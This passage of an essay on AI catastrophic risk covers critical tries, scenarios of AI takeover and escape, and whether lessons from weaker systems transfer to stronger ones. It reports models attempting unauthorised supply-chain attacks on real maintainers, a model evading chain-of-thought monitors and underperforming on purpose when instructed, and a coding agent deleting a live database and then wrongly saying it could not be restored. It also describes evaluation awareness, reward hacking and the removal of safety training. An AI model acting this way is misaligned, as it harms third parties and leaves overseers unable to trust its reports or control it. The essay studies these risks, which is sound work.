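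The same is true when the whole species is at stake. A small experiment near a supervolcano is a critical try if it could conceivably set off an eruption that kills everyone, but people can reasonably go ahead if they have good evidence that it won't cause one. Showing that a try is dangerous therefore requires showing that failure is reasonably likely, as well as that it would be final.

Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time. They landed on the Moon by practising at lower stakes until they had good reason to be confident. He thinks a core part of the worry about AI is that this method will not work, and he treats that as separate from the claim that a critical try exists.

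Yudkowsky has reasons for thinking AI is more dangerous than bottled water. People understand what happens inside current AI systems far less well than NASA's engineers understood conditions in space, and a superintelligent system would differ from anything its developers had tested by more than spaceflight differs from a test in a vacuum chamber. These are good reasons not to assume the risk is tiny, but they don't establish his view that it is close to 100 percent.

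### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

The timing of the critical try depends on which AIs could take power and how closely their actions would have to coincide. Carlsmith distinguishes four cases.

| Kind of advantage | What would have to happen for people to lose control |
|---|---|
| Unilateral | A single AI tries to take over, without help from other AIs |
| Coordination | A set of AIs all try to take over, and they work together |
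| Short-term correlation | A set of AIs all seek power within a short period, without working together |
| Long-term correlation | A set of AIs all seek power over a long period, without working together |

Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent any single AI from gaining a unilateral advantage, and should try to. They would have to keep the rest of the world strong compared with each AI by spreading power widely and continually improving defensive technology. This would be difficult if one system started far ahead of the others or could rapidly copy and improve itself.

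Much of the world's strength might come from other AIs. Defending a bank against a superintelligent hacker might take a superintelligent defender, and the same could be true for armies and AI overseers. If all these AIs coordinated, they might overpower everyone else. Carlsmith therefore considers a coordination advantage harder to avoid. People could rely more on defences that are not AI agents, or close the unmonitored channels through which AIs could make plans, but he expects this to be difficult with highly superintelligent systems. However, disaster would require all the AIs in the set to take part, which is a much more demanding condition than one system going wrong.

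Closing those channels would not help if many AIs sought power at the same time for a common reason. A war might give them all an opportunity, or one AI's visible attempt might prompt others to act before they lost their chance. Carlsmith considers a short-term correlation advantage even harder to avoid. Many AIs in use may also be copies of the same model, which would share any hidden fault.

If AIs had a long-term correlation advantage, it would be more worrying than a short-term one, because even loosely connected failures could add up to a disaster. But Carlsmith thinks it is easier to avoid, because people would have longer to notice and correct each failure. Suppose one AI escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto servers in one country, and six months later another AI does the same elsewhere. If people need three months to find and remove an escaped AI, they will have removed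 the first before the second escapes, but if they need a year, they will face both at once.

People won't necessarily know when AIs have reached any of these positions. Surviving one critical try also doesn't rule out another, since developers may later build a more powerful AI.

Yudkowsky rejects the hope that AIs will keep one another in check. He expects sufficiently capable AIs to make a deal with one another that excludes people. If he is wrong, a balance between AIs could make disaster much less likely. But if people relied on that balance and it broke down, they would still have no second attempt.

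### Christiano's and Marks's objections

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he said Yudkowsky often confused the second point with the claim that people cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try.

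Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot because they can study alignment failures in toy models, and because AI systems should become useful for alignment research well before they are catastrophically dangerous. He also sees no need for developers to leap from safe systems to dangerous ones, since they can keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually increases.

Christiano is more worried that developers can ignore lessons they could have learned. An aircraft maker whose planes keep crashing soon loses its customers, so it has to fix the planes. AI companies can probably make valuable products without solving alignment, so they may not have to solve it until it is too late. He concludes that the critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not that much harder for scientists.

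Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, objected that Yudkowsky's framing "downplays the importance of trial-and-error with non-critical tries." He also suggested that AIs may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch and correct the behaviour.

In 2026 Yudkowsky accused his opponents of misrepresenting him on purpose, and readers of his essay argued about whether Christiano and Marks had done so. One reader defended him with a comparison. If Alice asks whether she will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, telling her that selling paintings brings in money does not answer her question. Another reader reread the 2022 text and judged Christiano's summary a mild exaggeration and Marks's accurate. That seems about right. Yudkowsky did write that weaker systems would provide information, but "downplays" is a fair word because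 he spent much of the 2022 text explaining why that information would not help much.

### Will people learn enough beforehand?

Even without the misreadings, the two sides disagree about how much people can learn. In the same discussion, Marks restated his view in a form that includes critical tries. He wrote that each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe. He thinks people can substantially reduce it by preparing with weaker AIs, for instance by doing alignment research on them, using them as researchers, or strengthening society's defences. This repeats for a limited number of rounds, until either a catastrophe happens or people hand the remaining work to AIs that can handle it properly. The chance of getting through is again the product of the survival probabilities for each round.

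Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, is much less hopeful. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, he treats "first" as a matter of degree. Launching new astronauts in a capsule identical to ten that have returned safely is hardly a first try, but launching a rocket into orbit when nothing has been to space before is very much one. He places advanced AI fairly close to the rocket, partly because an AI may be able to recognize a test and behave differently in it. An AI might also change its aims after testing, once many copies of it are working together and coming across new ideas.

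Kokotajlo expects several attempts that cannot be repeated, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. If the only other problem were the usual optimism of people running a project, he would give a single attempt about a two-thirds chance of success. At those odds, two independent attempts would both succeed only 44 percent of the time (2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9). After allowing for competition between companies and for how poorly anyone understands AI, he puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90 percent if companies go ahead with their current plans. His overall estimate of the chance of disaster is lower, because governments might agree on good rules. He admits that he has no good way to calculate these numbers, so they are best read as a summary of his judgement.

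*AGI Ruin* gives deception as one of its main reasons for expecting too little learning. Suppose alignment problems appear one after another as AI becomes more intelligent, and AIs start pretending to be aligned about halfway through. Then about half of the problems will first appear after AIs have begun to hide them. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones and reproduce them accurately enough for the solutions to work outside it.

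Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, the later problems make no difference, and if they succeed, they can study the later problems as they come up. This is a good answer as long as researchers can tell whether they have succeeded. An AI that has stopped deceiving people and one that has become better at it may behave identically in a test, so researchers would need evidence besides behaviour.

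How much people can learn also depends on how long they have. According to a second-hand account of a conversation, in a comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, Christiano recently gave only a 40 percent chance of a slow AI takeoff, meaning that the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. If the account is accurate, a leading advocate of learning along the way thinks there will probably be less time to learn than a slow takeoff would allow.

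### Does the world itself limit the damage?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will get into such a position at all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people remained in control. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, because organizations have to change how they work before a new capability makes much difference. Electric motors did little for measured productivity until factory owners learned to rearrange their factories around production lines, nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station.

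They argue that AI spreads especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero took a few hours to teach itself games such as chess by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated rounds of driving and collecting data, but this took over two decades because developers could expand each round only as far as safety allowed. Institutions can also tighten the rules after a failure. After stock prices briefly collapsed in 2010, possibly in part because of automated trading, institutions introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers. If AI continues in this way, society's slowness to adopt it will keep most failures small enough to correct.

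Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They oppose extraordinary restrictions on AI and prefer to make society more resilient through many smaller measures. One of their objections, which Stephen Downes quotes in a commentary, is that such restrictions respond to "anticipated harms rather than realized or demonstrated ones."

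It is reasonable to want evidence of harm before restricting most technologies, since a government that acted on every feared harm would ban a lot of harmless things. But if a failure would be irrecoverable, people have to act before it happens, as Bostrom pointed out. Governments can still ask for evidence short of the disaster itself, such as a failed attempt by an AI to seize control of something.

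Critics have also disputed the comparison with older technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Kokotajlo's group, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it.

The strongest reply is that slow adoption restrains only those who choose whether to adopt. A hospital can refuse to use an AI until regulators approve it. But the critical try that Kokotajlo describes happens inside an AI company, when it lets its AI run the research that produces the next one. This can happen before any hospital adopts the AI or any regulator approves it, and an AI acting without permission would not wait for approval either. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's risks come mainly from deployment,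 not development. Their view helps here only if a company's use of AI in its own research counts as deployment and is subject to similar restraints.

They also say that they are describing the median outcome, without probabilities, and don't know what will come after the world they describe. The median is a poor guide when one failure can end the process. If there were a 90 percent chance that AI was a normal technology, nearly all the risk of permanent loss could still lie in the other 10 percent. Their best response is that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal, so anyone who proposes such measures has to weigh that harm.

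### What stands between capability and permanent loss

An AI could be extremely capable and still be far from causing permanent loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes what would have to go wrong in between. It distinguishes human extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilization and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have no realistic way to regain influence over their future. It stresses that evidence of severe disruption is not yet evidence of any of these. Extinction is especially hard to explain, because people live in very different circumstances all over the world and some might adapt.

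Their analysis includes a sequence of six barriers that would have to fail. In plain terms:

- alignment fails, so the AI pursues harmful aims;
- evaluation fails, so nobody discovers this in time;
- containment fails, so the AI can reach things it can use to do harm;
- governance fails, so companies and governments allow the danger to continue;
- intervention fails, so people cannot stop the harm once it is under way;
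- preservation or recovery fails, so people cannot keep or rebuild what they need.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities, but a made-up example shows why the six barriers should not be treated as independent. If each had a 50 percent chance of failing independently, all six would fail about 1.6 percent of the time. But an AI that was very good at deception might get past evaluation, containment and intervention for the same reason. If those three always failed together, the chance of all six failing would be about 6 percent, four times as high.

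Permanent disempowerment could also happen without any recognizable critical try. People might hand over one decision after another to AI, come to depend on it, and eventually lose the institutions they would need to take back control. Each step might look reasonable and even reversible when they took it. People could then suffer an irrecoverable loss even if developers never built an AI able to seize power.

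### What would make the premises false

AIs will never gain a decisive strategic advantage if their abilities level off first, if governments stop development in time, or if the rest of the world stays strong enough to defeat them. To rely on the last of these, people would have to know that no single AI could win, and also that the AIs defending them either could not win together or would not all turn on them within a short time.

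The premise that people's safety then depends on what AIs choose to do is hard to dispute on its own, because an AI that people could reliably stop from taking over would not have a decisive strategic advantage. People might keep the ability to stop an AI by reading its plans from its internal workings and shutting it down before it acted. One participant in the 2026 discussion placed much of their remaining hope in this. Another replied that the company would discover its AI plotting and carry on anyway, for fear that a competitor would catch up.

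People could recover from a takeover if they kept what they needed to recover somewhere the AI could not reach. They could also recover if the AI took only limited power or gave it back, but counting on either would again mean relying on the AI's choices.

People will have learned enough beforehand if the critical try closely resembles earlier ones that went well. Kokotajlo suggests large, realistic tests of situations very similar to the real one, and methods that prevent the AI from recognizing them as tests. But the tested AI could not have the power to disempower humanity, because the test would then itself be the critical try. Developers would still have to judge how much this difference between the tests and the real situation matters.

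## What failures of weaker systems can teach about stronger ones

A minor failure can prepare people for a serious one only if the two are alike in relevant ways. Transfer is the degree to which lessons from weaker systems or safer conditions hold for stronger systems or dangerous conditions. The entomologists who put a net over a tree and its bees had almost perfect transfer, because the spray killed netted bees the same way it killed free ones. AI developers have to learn about systems that could do great harm by studying systems that can do little. They can draw the wrong lesson if conditions change between the test and real use, if a failure stays hidden during the test, or if a system behaves differently when it recognizes a test or when little is at stake.

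### When conditions change

In August 1993 NASA lost contact with its $813 million Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. According to Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, the most likely explanation is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidizer vapours during the eleven-month flight, and that these collected in the feed lines in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted.

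NASA's engineers knew the relevant physics and chemistry extremely well. They could spin a probe in a centrifuge to imitate a launch and run it in a vacuum chamber to imitate space, but neither test would reproduce eleven months of slow leakage without gravity. They had experience from earlier probes, but each had a different design and mission. Yudkowsky concludes that no statistical guarantee carries over when test conditions differ from the conditions of use.

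He is right about guarantees, but weaker evidence can still be very useful, and it was enough to get the probe almost to Mars. NASA could also afford to try again. A later probe, Mars Global Surveyor, carried copies of most of the lost instruments to Mars.

The easiest way to test an AI system is to ask it what it would do. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model tried to slip malicious code into software maintained by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment before the model submitted the code, with simulated responses from the outside world. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the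 exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would do harm. Yet it still attacked in every observed run, even after sixteen edits. With an added section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. For some of them, the gap between their answers and their actions depended on how the question was worded.

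A developer who relied on the questions would have correctly concluded that Mythos 5 could tell what was out of bounds, but that conclusion would not have protected the maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they could not check this without details of the training.

Long tasks are also hard to test in a short time. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an earlier model, Mythos Preview, more widely for autonomous work. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after this review, during monitored internal use.

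### When the system itself changes

Even with perfect test conditions, a stronger system may fail differently from a weaker one. A common failure in weak systems is reward hacking, in which an AI scores well on its stated objective by exploiting a loophole. Most known examples are harmless, and developers can usually fix them by changing the objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies what happens to reward hacking as the AI becomes more capable.

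In their model, the designer's preferences are too complex to write down, so the agent maximizes an approximation of them. To define a catastrophe, they compare two agents that have no information about what the designer wants. One is a robot controlled by an untrained neural network. It falls over and lies there, which is useless but leaves the world as it was. The other is a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images. It would rearrange the world until the images scored highly, and people probably could not live in the result. An outcome counts as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes.

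Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, virtually any fixed objective that rewards results will lead to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe. A weak agent's harmless failures can therefore come from the same flaw that would cause a catastrophe in a strong agent, while giving little indication of how severe that catastrophe would be.

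This result leaves room for iterative development because it concerns a fixed objective, and developers who iterate can revise theirs. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces outcomes that are both safe and valuable. Developers who raised capability gradually could stop within that range if they could tell when they were about to leave it.

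### When failures stay hidden

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) argued that people will probably survive advanced AI if iterative design can solve alignment, because they will see the problems and fix them. He concluded that researchers should concentrate on how iterative design can fail. Researchers often discuss two ways, a sudden jump in capability and an AI that deliberately deceives its developers, but Wentworth thinks some more ordinary ones are harder to avoid.

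He imagines a software executive who is worried about errors and pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers fix some errors but stop their programs from reporting others. The dashboard improves, but customers have as many problems as before, and eventually more, because nobody can fix the errors that go unreported.

Wentworth says reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works in the same way. In RLHF, people judge an AI's outputs, and developers train it to produce more of what they approve of. This removes faults that people notice. But an output with a fault that people overlook gets the same approval as a good one, so training also favours faults that people tend to overlook. This can happen even if the AI has no intention to deceive and little ability. Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods because it makes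 the remaining problems less visible.

Organizations hide problems from themselves all the time, and humanity has survived. Wentworth thinks this is because humanity was hard to wipe out with twentieth-century abilities. One reader suggested, more hopefully, that a badly run company or government usually collapses before it can do that much damage, and its members move on to better ones. That protection depends on having many organizations, none of which can destroy the rest when it collapses.

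A failure can also stay hidden because nobody thinks to look for it. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works perfectly, and shares the plans without asking whether people could easily turn it into a bomb. Testing the generator's power output would not have led him to ask. An AI could suggest what to ask, but then people would need to judge its advice. Wentworth compares them to a medieval lord who has never seen gunpowder. One adviser tells the lord that a certain powder will explode, and another says it lets people see distant places. The lord could mix the powder to find out who is right, but he would risk an explosion.

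He also quotes Christiano on goals that are hard to measure. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try different arguments and see which work. That kind of trial and error can't be used to help Bob decide *whether* to vote for her, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well.

### Iteration by degrees

Wentworth's critics objected that he divides the possibilities too neatly into worlds where iteration works and worlds where it fails. RLHF fixes some problems and hides others. If difficulty could fall anywhere along a range, a method that fixes more problems than it hides could decide the outcome in the middle of the range, even if it would be useless for the hardest problems.

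Wentworth replied that companies will do the easy kind of iteration anyway, because engineers fix what customers complain about. Extra research on RLHF would then matter only if alignment were slightly too hard to solve through ordinary commercial work but just easy enough to solve with the extra research, which he thinks is very unlikely. He puts the chance that relying on iteration will fail at close to 100 percent.

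The critics have the stronger argument. Wentworth shows that human approval is a flawed signal, but to be so confident he would need to know how often the flaw outweighs the benefit, and his examples can't establish that. Treating this as a matter of degree isn't necessarily reassuring, though. Another reader pointed out that iteration may eventually find a solution, but not within the number of attempts available. The problem also changes between attempts as AIs become more capable.

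Max Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, agrees with Wentworth that iteration would probably fail but denies that anyone can know this in advance. He imagines starting with an AI equivalent to a thousand very clever people working at high speed. Its developers have trained it to accept correction and report its own faults and can read its reasoning, while specialists watch it constantly. His rough guesses are a 25 percent chance of disaster from a sudden jump in capability, 50 percent from deception, and 70 percent from confusion about what the developers should aim for. If these are independent, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent.

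Wentworth answered that training can reward an AI for *writing* that it has searched its own mind for faults, but not for actually searching. Faking the search may well be easier. More generally, he thinks that people who use something easy to observe as evidence about something hard to observe are usually not measuring what they think they are. That is too sweeping, since doctors learn a good deal about infections from a thermometer, but it is more plausible when the person or AI being measured can influence the reading.

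Harms had anticipated part of this. Someone who suspects that beavers build dams to stop the sound of running water can play the sound through a speaker and see whether a beaver builds a dam over it. But Harms has an imaginary critic point out that the beaver does not know anyone is watching.

### When a system recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition that it is probably being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness, measured by how often a model's written reasoning mentioned it, had risen from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run. They also found evidence that models act covertly against their instructions less often when they recognize a test.

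A model that recognizes when it is being tested can look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the tests it doesn't recognize and none of those it does. If it recognizes 2 percent of tests, it misbehaves in 9.8 percent of them overall. That figure falls to 7.9 percent if it recognizes 20.6 percent of tests, and to 1 percent if it recognizes 90 percent, even though its behaviour outside tests is unchanged.

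Something like this may have affected the comparison by Järviniemi and colleagues. Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never continued the attack. They think part of this improvement may have come about because it reasoned more often that it might be in an alignment test. They excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it recognized the simulation so often that they could not trust the results. It is therefore hard to tell from this experiment whether the newest models had improved or had become better at noticing tests.

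A model may also behave *worse* in a test because it thinks nothing real is at stake. That explanation is less reassuring than it seems, because the model can mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

Researchers can look beyond a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. They call a model monitorable if a person or another program can detect misbehaviour from such evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), when researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately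 do badly on tests without being detected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out simulated sabotage.

Forkast, a news site, reports that when researchers told the models to evade oversight, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's misbehaviour but less than 11 percent of Astra's. It also reports that a score for how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning rose from 16.1 to 60.9 percent.

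Astra did this under instruction rather than by choice. OpenAI said that it had found no evidence of hidden messages in Astra's reasoning and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions in its broader tests. Still, developers built and tested the monitor itself on weaker systems, and in this case its success did not carry over even to the next generation. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading a model's chain of thought.

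### Finding a costly failure cheaply

AISI tested Astra before its public release to see whether it would repeat the kind of attack that Mythos 5 had attempted. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet appeared to be accessible by accident. They wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times. Other AI models simulated the computers and people that Astra dealt with, so it could not reach anything real. The researchers switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block hacking, to see what Astra itself would do.

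In a supply-chain attack, a hacker plants malicious code in software that the target uses. Nobody suggested such an attack to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and its instructions covered only certain parts of the simulated network. But in some runs it picked a public software project, created a fake identity, and tried to get the maintainer to accept malicious code. It tried to deliver the code in 29.2 percent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 percent. An older model, GPT-5.5, never did so, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the model was stuck on an earlier step, such as proving to a website that it was human, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

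In the ten scenarios that had most often led to misbehaviour, the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Astra then attacked in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. In the same ten scenarios, it asked for permission at least once in 82 percent of runs, and always got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It treated this reply as permission in 44 percent of runs, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automatic.

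Souly and colleagues consider simulation awareness the main limitation. They believe it may have caused some of the misbehaviour, in which case the rates would overstate how often Astra would misbehave in the real world. They still find the behaviour concerning, and the earlier incidents had shown that models sometimes do such things to real people.

The simulation is good evidence that people can study a harmful failure with little harm. It hurt no one, allowed a comparison of three generations, and showed that a one-sentence correction removed most of the problem. Tests of weaker systems had also provided some warning. In July 2026, Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reported AISI's finding that every model it tested sometimes cheated in hacking evaluations by taking actions that were out of scope or explicitly forbidden.

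But AISI knew what to simulate because models had already attacked real targets, which was survivable but not harmless. AISI said that a full assessment would require spotting failures that no earlier model had shown, and called this an open technical question. Wentworth's fusion generator presents the same difficulty, because nobody knew what to ask.

The results also show that a lesson from one setting may not apply in another. OpenAI tested the same two models in realistic browsing and office settings, where Astra was much less likely than Sol to take destructive actions such as making unauthorized transactions. Iteration seems to have worked there, but in AISI's hacking scenarios Astra, the newer model, did worse. A developer who tested in only one of these settings and assumed the result would hold in the other would have been wrong.

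### How large is the step to the next system?

Lessons carry over more easily between similar systems, which is partly why Christiano puts hope in increasing an AI's intelligence gradually. Whether recent steps have been small depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one Capabilities Index. The best score on the index has risen fairly steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year.

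Results on a single test can change much more abruptly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was its hardest hacking test yet, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra also solved it in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

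The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would do against a well-defended company. These problems matter less for the comparison between models, if Sol had the same advantages.

A steady improvement can produce a jump like this when a task has many steps. Suppose an attack requires 50 steps and fails if any of them fails. A model that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time completes the attack 0.5 percent of the time (0.9⁵⁰). At 99 percent per step, it completes 61 percent of attacks, and at 99.9 percent, it completes 95 percent. Researchers would have more warning if they measured success at each step than if they counted only completed attacks, where they would see almost nothing and then almost complete success.

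This matters for transfer because many of the most harmful things an AI could do take many steps. A developer may have learned a lot about a model that starts them but never finishes, and then have to deal with one that usually finishes. An overall index is a poor guide to whether that is about to happen. The changes that matter for safety are in what the system can do to people and how well people can detect it. By those measures, the change from Sol to Astra was large.

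### Can calculation replace trial?

When a trial would be too dangerous and people can't learn enough from smaller ones, they can try to calculate what will happen. Nuclear physicists did this twice, getting one answer right and the other badly wrong.

In 1942, during early work on the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so the reaction might then spread through the whole atmosphere. The physicists compared the energy that fusion would add to a region of very hot air with the energy it would lose, mainly as radiation. If the loss is always greater, the reaction dies out. They were satisfied that the reaction would die out, and in July 1945 they went ahead with the first test, Trinity. In a fuller report the next year, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that the loss exceeded the gain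 at every temperature, even with generous values for reaction rates that nobody had measured. They still wanted further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

In the Castle Bravo test of March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific. The designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers had counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, which fuses easily, and had assumed that lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing. But fast neutrons from the explosion split the lithium-7 too, producing more tritium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

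Konopinski and his colleagues looked for an upper limit, so where a value was uncertain, they chose one that made ignition look more likely. The Bravo designers made a best estimate, which left much less room for a mistake. But choosing values as Konopinski did protects only against errors in quantities that somebody has thought to include. If nitrogen had been capable of a reaction that nobody had considered, as lithium-7 was, his calculation could have missed it too.

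Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain what this means for very small risks. When an argument concludes that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, that is the chance *if the argument is sound*. The argument may be flawed because its theory is wrong, because its model leaves something out, or because somebody made a mistake in the calculation. The full probability is

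P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose the argument puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand when the argument is flawed, that possibility adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the argument's estimate. Making the calculation more precise would hardly help, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

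The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. It may be tiny, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion, and people who set it high without reason could use the formula to block almost anything. Still, the formula shows that nobody should accept a one-in-a-billion estimate from an argument that has even a small chance of being wrong, unless they have other reasons to think the disaster is unlikely.

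AI researchers are in a weaker position than the physicists were, because they have no well-understood effect like the radiation loss that would stop the process whatever else happened. The theorem by Marklund and colleagues identifies conditions that lead to catastrophe, but researchers can't use it to calculate how likely a particular system is to cause one.

Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent arguments, because a flaw in one may leave the others intact. A developer might argue that a system behaves well in tests, that its written reasoning looks harmless, and that it lacks the skills to do serious damage. All three arguments could be wrong for the same reason if the system recognized tests and adjusted its behavior to pass them. It could then behave well, write harmless-looking reasoning, and do badly on tests of dangerous skills.

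## Reversibility: which failures can be undone

Developers can't foresee every failure, but they can try to make the unforeseen ones easy to undo. The cost, speed and completeness of undoing a failure matter, and so does what happens if nobody acts. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that some effects fade once people stop causing them, while others last until somebody reverses them. Noise from a factory stops when the machines stop, but the arsenic that American farmers sprayed on their orchards stayed in the soil.

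### From a deleted database to a dependent institution

The smallest thing to undo is a single action. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, reported that Replit's AI coding agent had deleted his live database after he told it to change nothing. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but he tried the restore function and it worked.

Backups sometimes fail. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted the company's main database by mistake. GitLab then discovered that none of its five backup methods was working properly. It recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer happened to have made six hours earlier, but lost everything users had entered since then. Even a perfect backup restores only the database. It can't undo what people did because the records were wrong, such as a pharmacy giving patients the wrong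 drugs.

A running system is easy to stop, at least while its operators control it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users, days after releasing it. Stopping a system prevents further harm but doesn't undo the harm it has already done. Suppose an AI assistant emails a stranger a file of customers' passwords and medical records. The company can shut the assistant down in seconds and have the customers choose new passwords, which makes the old ones useless. But it can't replace their medical histories or make the stranger forget them.

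A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can download and run a copy, and the company cannot recall those copies. It can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one will keep it. Safety training offers little protection, because people with the weights can remove it. In *BadLlama* (2023), researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities.

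The release itself is therefore about as irreversible as anything a developer does, though some of its effects fade. Better models make old ones less attractive, and defenders can fix the software flaws that a model helps attackers find. Protecting people against a disease that a model had helped someone make would be much harder. Supporters of open models value the permanence because no company can take away a tool that researchers and small firms depend on.

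Dependence is the hardest thing to undo, and it can grow without any failure to draw attention to it. If a tax office had let an AI assess returns for twenty years, it could switch the AI off in a moment, but its human assessors would have retired and nobody would remember the old procedures. The office would have to recruit new staff while returns piled up, and there might be nobody left to train them.

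Skills may fade much faster than that. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the change and 22.4 percent afterwards. The researchers did not assign the centres at random, so something else may have caused the drop. The doctors could also presumably recover their skill with practice. An institution can keep such skills by regularly working without the system, but it has to devote resources to that practice while the system is working well and the practice seems unnecessary.

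### What keeping an option open is worth

Two papers from 1974 showed how to put a value on reversibility. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considered the development of natural land, and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both papers found that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average make irreversible decisions too readily, even if they don't mind taking risks.

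Suppose a project yields 10 now. Later it either yields another 20 or causes a loss of 30, with equal probability. Its value depends on what the planner can do in between:

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
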